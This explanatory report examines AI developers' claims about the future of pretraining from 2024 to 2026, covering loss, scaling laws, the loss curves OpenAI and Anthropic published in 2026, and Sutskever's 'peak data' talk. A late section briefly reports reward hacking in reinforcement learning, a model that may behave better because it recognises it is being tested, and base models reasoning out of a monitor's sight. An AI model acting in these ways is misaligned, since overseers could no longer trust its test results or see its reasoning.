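# What AI developers said about the future of pretraining, 2024 to 2026

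## What pretraining is and what can be claimed about its future

Pretraining is the first phase in making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. In this phase the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. Between 2024 and 2026, developers of the largest models variously said in public that pretraining was ending, that it had reached no limit, and that it had just produced their biggest gains. The disagreement matters to lawmakers because, as Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the rules for advanced AI that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were about to enact or revise largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the way to more capable systems.

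The statements are hard to weigh partly because the speakers were often talking about different things. Readers need some knowledge of what pretraining does and how engineers measure it to tell those things apart.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that, given the same sequence, the model would assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this over a vast quantity of web pages, books and code. It can use so much text because the text itself contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

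Researchers call the result a base model. It has absorbed a lot of knowledge, but it only continues text, and it may well follow a question with a list of similar questions. Post-training covers everything that developers do to the model after this point. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which trains the model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour its developers want. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass certain tests, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that RL teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder and the chief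 science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Speakers differ in how much emphasis they give each phase's contribution to the finished product. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote in November 2026 that a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a "compressor", and then draws out the model's latent abilities with prompting, fine-tuning or RL. (Prediction and compression are the same skill, because someone who can predict a text well needs to store only the parts they failed to predict.) Pachocki concedes that the line between the phases can blur. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) divides the work a little differently. He says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software (the harness) lets it apply what it knows.

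The two phases also require separate engineering. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a trillion-parameter model, describes a framework for pretraining decisions, built around scaling, and a separate recipe for RL. The company's announcement, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*, reports the finished model's results on science and coding benchmarks and the base model's results on held-out text. Few launches include the latter. A customer who notices that a new chatbot is better can't tell which phase made the difference.

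### Loss and perplexity

The standard test of a base model is how well it predicts held-out text, which the developer keeps out of training for this purpose. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". An engineer gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for each of the other target tokens. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gave "really" a probability of 0.02, "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.05. The negative logarithms are 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00, so the loss is 2.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

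Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so it is the same measurement on another scale. In the chocolate example it is about 17, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 17 tokens. A loss of 1.0 is a perplexity of about 2.72, and a loss of 0.8 is a perplexity of about 2.23. People in the industry often say "perplexity" but quote its logarithm, which is the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, proposes perplexity as a shared measure and gives log-perplexities from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. Perplexity is never below 1, so any published figure below 1 must be a loss.

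Two developers' losses are usually not comparable, because they test on different text and use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token even when the model is no worse. In a comment that *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested using bits per byte, which measures the loss relative to the raw length of the text. If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another three, a loss of 1.0 on the first and 0.75 on the second both equal about 0.36 bits per byte. This corrects for the different tokenizers, but the two companies still have to agree on a common test text.

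A model's loss also doesn't always reflect its capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity. Kaplan makes the same point about RL as a whole, which does not affect the pretrained model's loss.

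### The scaling law

The case for building ever larger models rests on how predictably this loss falls with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan now runs Anthropic's science, and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, guided the project. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) says that most AI researchers before the 2020s looked to new architectures for progress, and that Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, credit these laws with leading them to their current approach.

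In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives, the law is

loss = floor + A × compute^(−exponent)

The floor is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because text is never wholly predictable. A sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent sets how fast that part falls as compute grows. The 2020 formula had no floor, though Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. Its exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss. In *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) describes the pattern as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. When the formula includes a floor, only the reducible part of the loss follows a straight line.

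The numbers in the following example are invented. Let the floor be 0.6, the reducible part at today's compute 0.4, and the exponent 0.1.

| Compute (today = 1) | Reducible part | Loss | Fall from the row above | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 1.000 | | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.918 | 0.082 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.852 | 0.065 | 2.35 |

All the rows lie exactly on the curve, apart from rounding. The first step added nine units of compute and the second added ninety, but the second reduced the loss by less. Per unit of extra compute, the second step reduced the loss about a thirteenth as much as the first. People who say that scaling still works and people who say that returns are diminishing are therefore both right, and are describing the same curve. Halving the reducible part of the loss from 0.4 to 0.2 would take 1,024 times today's compute.

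Whether smaller reductions in loss bring smaller improvements in use is a separate, unsettled question. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. OpenAI's chief scientist expects that as models approach it, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, and he reports that his company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* raises the doubt that loss and mathematical skill may move together because everything at these companies improves over time. A claim of "diminishing returns" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies the kind of return, such as lower loss or greater mathematical skill.

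### Five claims that run together

The abstract of Caputo's paper has a sentence typical of early 2025. It puts side by side the growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and the news that major companies were turning to "reasoning" methods instead. A wall could mean that the curve had broken, that the text had run out, or that the next run cost too much, and the turn to reasoning was a decision about where to spend. At least five claims hide in talk of this kind:

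1. The scaling law still holds (or has failed).
2. Usable data is running out.
3. More pretraining no longer pays for its cost.
4. This laboratory's last run went well, or badly.
5. New compute is going to RL instead.

To test whether the scaling law holds, a laboratory would train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and record the loss it predicts for a much larger model. It would then train that model with the same recipe and measure its loss on the same held-out text. A loss that matches the prediction would confirm the law over that range. If large models at more than one laboratory repeatedly had higher losses than predicted, despite having enough data, that would be strong evidence against the law.

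A chart of loss by release date is weaker evidence, because the recipe changes along with the compute. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart but said he would still love to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a developer with fewer chips than the largest laboratories, says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. If the company's own measurement is even roughly right, better methods can lower loss with no growth in compute.

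The fit itself is open to dispute. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, a set of university lecture slides, describes the loss in the 2020 results as falling by a fixed amount each time size is multiplied by the same factor. In the invented example, that would give a loss of about 0.835 after the second step, compared with 0.852 under the power law. This small gap appears only after a hundredfold increase in compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed published scaling laws and found that researchers differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the optimization method, and that any of these can change the conclusion.

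There is some theoretical reason to expect the gains from scaling to end eventually. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports on work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who trace the scaling law to interference between concepts, which arises because models fit many concepts into too few internal dimensions. Wider models have more dimensions, which reduces the interference. The researchers expect this source of improvement to stop once a model's width equals the size of its vocabulary. Their explanation comes from a heavily simplified model, though they found the predicted pattern in the output layers of four families of open models.

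The claim about data can be true even if the scaling law holds, because the law has always depended on model size and data growing together. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss then falls predictably, but that returns diminish if only one of them grows. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a worse loss than the law predicts. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and the date at which text runs out depends on that ratio. The claim would be confirmed if a laboratory had compute to spare, had used the good text it could get, and saw its loss drift above the curve by the amount expected from a data shortage. Large runs that stayed on the curve with the help of new sources, such as text written by other models, would refute it, at least for now.

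Whether more pretraining is worth the money depends on the price of compute, the efficiency of the recipe, the extra expense of running a larger model for every user, and what customers will pay for the improvement, so it can't be determined from a loss curve. Magic puts the compute bill for its DeepSeek-matching run at about half a million dollars. A method like that could make a run worthwhile that would have been a waste a year earlier, even though the scaling law hadn't changed. The best confirmation would be a laboratory's own comparison of what the next dollar buys in pretraining and what it buys elsewhere. Outsiders mostly have to infer this from companies' behaviour, which is ambiguous because a company that keeps building larger base models may be earning its money back or may simply be afraid of falling behind.

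A single good or bad training run is much weaker evidence about the scaling law than headlines suggest. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay that describes itself as largely "vibes", disputes that a bigger model with more compute automatically improves. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* gives examples of what goes wrong, drawn from a conversation and partly from rumour. Many large models consist of sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Some training methods instead let the experts choose their tokens. Whether an expert picks a token can then depend on tokens that come later in the text, so the model trains on information it will not have in use. According to rumour, this caused the disappointing performance of Meta's Llama 4. The same notes report that a number format with too few digits slowed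 the first training of GPT-4, because a large running total stops growing when each small addition is rounded away.

A pretraining run can go badly because of a bug, or well because the lab fixed an old mistake, so its result alone may not show whether the scaling law holds. Checking a claim based on such a result requires the loss the lab predicted before the run and the loss it got, and ideally a second run with the fault removed.

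The claim that new compute is going to RL is in principle the easiest to check, because a breakdown of training compute by phase over several models would confirm or refute it, but developers seldom publish one. Even when the claim is true, it implies little about the others, because a company may shift spending to RL while pretraining still works as well as ever, if RL is new and its early gains take little compute. Those gains can be large. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports Anthropic's figures for three successive Claude Sonnet models whose capability scores rose while their pretraining loss hardly changed. How long RL can keep improving the same base model is an open question. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent further progress in post-training depends on better pretraining, and think it plausible that existing base models are already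 good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

To evaluate a statement about the future of pretraining, a reader first needs to know which of the five claims the speaker is making, since a reply to one often doesn't answer another. The reader then needs to know whether the speaker measures progress by loss on a fixed text, benchmark scores of a finished product, or impression. It also matters what the speaker could gain from being believed, such as investment, customers, chips or a rule that binds competitors. Some of these statements are now two years old, so the reader can ask what anyone has checked since.

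## The pretraining loss figures published in late 2026

Executives who made claims about pretraining in 2024 and 2025 did not show their audiences the company loss curves they had seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, with a post by Pachocki, its chief scientist. Microsoft soon added a figure for one of its models, and on 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response. Raschka, who had insisted through 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, was glad that a closed laboratory had finally published some evidence.

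These figures are the closest thing to a measurement for checking the earlier claims, but they are not independent. Each company tested its own models on text that the public can't inspect, and published its results during a debate about rules. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, while Kaplan thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. In the figures' favour, Pachocki says that publishing gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, which companies don't do lightly.

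### OpenAI's series and Microsoft's single figure

Pachocki tested every model on the same held-out text from OpenAI's internal codebase, a test that OpenAI's engineers had favoured for some time. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* reports that a member of the team behind that model said the internal codebase, which OpenAI knows is not public, was still its best held-out set, and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.) The secrecy matters because a model may have memorised anything that resembles its training data, so a change that only improves memorisation would look like a gain in intelligence.

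In a footnote, Pachocki concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. He chose the codebase anyway because it supplies the numbers OpenAI relies on most to judge its pretraining. His text gives rounded values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an unnamed model, which is at about 0.76. The more precise values in the table come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart).

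| Model | Year | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| OpenAI internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

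GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the internal model of November 2026 assigned it about 48%.

The table leaves out several models on OpenAI's chart. Zvi Mowshowitz went through all the points on the chart and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He put GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-4.5 and thought improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

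Microsoft's 0.819 is the only figure from another company that is directly comparable with OpenAI's. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman says that Microsoft ran MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's evaluation set with OpenAI's permission. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the units match. Suleyman puts the result "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had an interest in appearing that close to the leader, but OpenAI knows Sol's score and could contradict him. Microsoft's single figure can't show a trend. If OpenAI's training data resembles its own code in style, its models have an advantage on this test that Microsoft's lacks, so 0.819 may slightly understate how good Microsoft's model is.

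### Anthropic's series

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. thezvi had expected securities law to keep the company from publishing any loss figures before its quiet period ended on 14 December, but Kaplan published some on 4 December. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports from his charts. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score.

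| Model | Year | Loss (Anthropic's units) | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
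| Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September | 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

IT之家's scores for the three Sonnets match these, apart from rounding. Both outlets copied their scores from Kaplan, so the match suggests that they copied correctly but doesn't confirm what Anthropic measured.

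The two companies' losses can't be compared directly because they use different test texts and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A direct comparison would make Claude 1, from March 2023, far better than the best model OpenAI had in November 2026 (0.313 against 0.732), which is absurd. Converting the losses to percentages doesn't help much. Anthropic's loss fell by 28% from Claude 1 to the November internal model, and OpenAI's fell by about 20% from GPT-4 to its own internal model. But each loss includes a floor that no model can get below, and the floor differs between texts. If Anthropic's test text is more predictable than OpenAI's code, the same improvement in a model will produce a larger percentage fall on Anthropic's text.

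Even comparing the shapes of the curves takes some care, because a change that helps a model predict code will bend OpenAI's curve, but will bend Anthropic's only to the extent that Anthropic's test text contains code.

### The flat years

Apart from the drop at the end, the most striking feature of OpenAI's chart is how little changes between 2023 and the end of 2025. Because of what a point on the chart represents, this does not prove that the pessimists who talked of a wall in late 2024 were right.

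RL leaves the base model's loss unchanged, so every product built on one base model has the same loss. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and so do the three Claude Sonnets. The simplest explanation is that the models in each group share a base model or use nearly identical ones, though the equal figures don't prove it. If so, o1's point on the chart reflects OpenAI's decision to spend its effort elsewhere rather than a new attempt at pretraining. A flat stretch therefore shows that a company shipped no better base model in that period, but not why.

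OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 with a pretraining loss of 0.876, clearly below GPT-4o's. But o3, released later, had a loss of 0.902, and by thezvi's reading GPT-5.2 was still near GPT-4's level at the end of the year. So OpenAI could make a better base model during the years when losses were flat, but it kept building its main products on weaker ones.

Cost is the most likely reason. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference (the computing needed to run a model for its users). For about a year, according to the article, the trade-off did not favour pretraining, because larger base models cost more to run and RL was offering large gains on models that companies already had.

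A flat line on a chart of loss by date can even hide progress in pretraining itself. The blogger tmychow estimated in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that mid-2024 models such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. If so, OpenAI had matched GPT-4's loss with a much smaller model, which is a substantial engineering gain.

None of this proves that scaling was working. A company whose large training run had disappointed would also have kept shipping its old base model, and the run would be missing from the chart because OpenAI chose which models to plot. The flat years are consistent with a limit to scaling, a shortage of computing power, or a sensible commercial preference for RL.

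GPT-4.5 is the only data point from those years that might test the scaling law, but it is hard to test the law without more data. tmychow says that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and that its performance was on trend or slightly above. The losses were about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. With the 2020 exponent, ten times the compute should remove about 11% of the reducible loss, which is the part above some floor. If the floor on this text were zero, GPT-4.5 should have reached about 0.81, and its actual loss was well above that. If the floor were 0.6, an invented figure, only 0.31 of GPT-4's loss would be reducible, and the predicted loss would be 0.876, which is what OpenAI reported. Nobody knows the floor, so the two losses can't show whether the scaling law held. The exponent also comes from much smaller models tested on different text, and OpenAI may have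 changed its method between the two models.

If someone at OpenAI had said in 2024 or 2025 that its flagship products were improving because their base models were getting better, the flat years on the chart would be evidence against that narrower claim, at least as measured on code. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

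### The fall in 2026

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, analysed OpenAI's chart within days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. A released model appears on the chart at its release date, perhaps months after training ended, while an internal model can appear almost as soon as it exists, so mixing the two would make the end of the curve look steeper than it was.

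The ratio of 7.1 is a rough estimate. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, but some probably share a base model, so there are probably fewer than 13 independent data points. The comparison period also includes a steep fall. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, more than it fell over the next two and a half years. The line up to 2026 averages that early drop with the flat years. The chart therefore shows a steep fall, a long pause and another steep fall, so the latest fall is less novel than "seven times faster" suggests.

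In OpenAI's last footnote, Pachocki says the second fall came mostly from long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part from automation, although AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If so, several years of work reached the products at about the same time, and the fall would be real but partly a one-off, because that backlog would run out. The flat years fit this explanation well, because a company that kept its older base models while it worked on better methods and waited for bigger data centres would produce the same pause and drop.

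Another possibility is that AI systems now speed up the research that produces their successors, in which case the faster pace could last or increase. The best evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns capability rather than loss. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic's research from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument about whether the speed-up will continue.

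Forecasts depend heavily on which of these two explanations is right. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, but in almost a year and a half at the rate before 2026. The shorter estimate is a rough guide at best, since it applies a trend among released models to an unreleased one. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, so a slowdown in 2027 wouldn't show that AI had stopped speeding up research.

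The measurement may also exaggerate the change. According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the economics of scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. The small size matters less when comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the scores together and mostly cancels out. Repeated use of the set is a greater danger, because a research team that has chosen between methods for years by their score on one small set will gradually favour methods that happen to suit it.

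A change of tokenizer may also have distorted the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o moved to the newer o200k. thezvi relays a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. If, hypothetically, its tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and the fall between the two models would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the flat years look flatter, which would inflate METR's ratio. It couldn't produce the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in between, and Suleyman's remark that Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer doesn't suggest that it did.

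The test data was code, so some of the 2026 drop in loss may reflect specialisation in code. This doubt is simpler than the one about the tokenizer but gets less attention. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. Adding code usually lowers a model's loss on code, whether or not the model gets better at anything else. OpenAI had a strong reason to add it, since coding was one of the main commercial uses of AI in 2025 and 2026. Running the same models on general text would settle the question, and Pachocki says such a test would be informative for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

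Anthropic's curve provides a rough cross-check. The values 机器之心 lists for it show a milder steepening in 2026 than the sharp one the outlet describes. Loss fell by 0.063 from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It fell by another 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives 9 November, which makes the annual rate about 0.022, barely higher than before. Only the internal models show a clear change, with loss falling by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the internal November model, roughly double the earlier rate. The list has no values for the fourteen months before Mythos Preview, so it may miss an abrupt drop.

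Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 if its unreleased models count, but the speedup was far smaller than OpenAI's factor of seven. If AI were driving an acceleration across the industry, it should appear at both companies, though not necessarily to the same degree, whereas a backlog at one company or a quirk of its test would affect only that company's results. The evidence therefore favors OpenAI's own explanation for most of its drop, but only weakly, because the two companies test on different text.

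Training compute would be another check, but neither company has published it for each model. Anthropic did say that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations.

### Loss against capability

Kaplan's best evidence that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from RL comes from OpenAI's models. 机器之心 and IT之家 both report the comparison of OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's AECI scores.

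| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit based on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is weaker evidence against pretraining than it may seem, because GPT-4.5 was a conventional chat model and o3 had been through extensive RL for reasoning. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, which had a better base model and scored ten points higher. OpenAI's reasoning training added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. Both methods worked, but RL produced the larger gain between 2024 and 2025. The resulting models were probably also cheaper to sell, for the reasons Lohn gives.

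Over a longer period, capability has risen as loss has fallen. Between Fable 5 and the November internal model, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.025 and its AECI rose by more than 16 points. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived performance. But the relationship is loose even among recent models. Anthropic's August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower AECI, perhaps because its post-training was less advanced. Fable 5.1's AECI was almost five points higher than Fable 5's, though its loss was only 0.002 lower.

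Anthropic adapted the AECI from a public index by the research institute Epoch AI and added proprietary benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's documentation. The AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few data points connect the public data with the internal benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, as 机器之心 points out, which favours Claude in comparisons between the two companies. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 largely avoids this problem, since both are OpenAI models and Anthropic had no obvious reason to favour either. However, Anthropic chose that example and wanted to show that loss misleads.

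Epoch AI's public index supports Kaplan's point without relying on Anthropic's benchmarks. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress sped up by about 90% after April 2024, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and large-scale RL. OpenAI's loss hardly moved during most of that time. In 2026, METR found that OpenAI's loss was falling several times faster than before, yet the capability index showed no comparable jump, according to 机器之心. Someone inferring capability from loss would have missed an acceleration in 2024 and overestimated one in 2026.

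Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki concedes in OpenAI's post that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, but he values it because a fall in loss may come before abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ordinary benchmarks can't give that early sign, and they saturate. The tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely useless by GPT-4. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree more about whether to base a rule on loss than about what it measures.

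### How a developer could move the number

Loss would also be easy to manipulate if a rule depended on it. Kaplan appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A developer under a loss limit would want its loss to make its model look worse than it was, and 机器之心 lists the methods that Kaplan describes. Engineers normally reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule and measure a higher loss, yet have a model that was little worse after RL. It could train the model partly on another objective, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once and has no ordinary next-token loss. It could also let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text, so that the unfamiliar layout raised the loss.

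A developer could make its pretraining loss look worse without lying, and would lose almost nothing by doing so, because neither customers nor staff use a model for its pretraining loss. Capability scores are harder to understate, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its results. Kaplan thinks an auditor would catch misreporting more easily.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards riskier training. They could apply very intensive RL to small, cheap base models, and might hide ordinary next-token prediction inside the RL phase. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a flawed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than the intended goal. As evidence that larger base models are safer, Kaplan gives the misalignment scores of four recent models from an automated audit,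 where lower is better. From smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Four models is a very small sample, and he admits that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was under test, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor, but argues that the monitoring models will get stronger as well.

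No such limit existed when the companies made these measurements, so they were tempted instead to make their loss look low, to convince investors, customers or recruits that their pretraining was good. A company can do this by choosing a test text that suits its models, putting more text of that kind into training, and deciding which models to plot. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did this deliberately, but OpenAI's preference for code and the gaps in both published series mean it can't be ruled out. Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could run the base models on a text of their own choosing, which would test the 2026 fall far better than another chart from the companies.

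## Ilya Sutskever: "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end"

The best-known statement that pretraining was finished came from Ilya Sutskever, who had helped make it the industry's standard method. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024. On 13 December 2024 he spoke in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. New Savanna's *Ilya Sutskever* (2024) gives the title of the talk as "Sequence to sequence learning with neural networks: what a decade". Sutskever looked back at a paper he had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and showed his old slides again. On one of them he had concluded that a very big neural network trained on a very big dataset would certainly succeed. He said this was arguably the beginning of the scaling hypothesis.

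In a transcript reproduced in the blog post *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, Sutskever credits his former collaborators Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei with making pretraining work, and calls pretraining the driver of all the progress so far. He then says that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His next sentence is "Pre-training will end", without "as we know it". His reason is that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compares data to a fossil fuel and says the industry has reached "peak data".

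### The argument from "one internet"

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The compute available for training keeps growing.
2. The supply of data does not grow, because there is only one internet.
3. Pretraining in its present form needs more data whenever it uses more compute.
4. Nothing can replace the missing data without changing the method.

If all four are true, pretraining in its present form has to end. Sutskever said only that compute was growing and data was not. He didn't state the need for more data, which comes from the scaling law, under which data has to grow along with the model. The argument therefore assumes that the scaling law holds. If the law had failed, a second internet wouldn't have helped much. Sutskever was making a claim about the supply of data, and people who quote the talk as an admission that scaling had stopped working have it nearly backwards.

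According to The Verge's report, *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, Sutskever believed that existing data could still take AI further. When discussing what would follow pretraining, he mentioned agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), synthetic data (training data generated by models), and extra computing while a model works out its answer, as in OpenAI's o1. He also cited the relation between body size and brain mass in biology as a precedent for "some kind of different scaling". He seems to have expected a new form of scaling to replace the old one.

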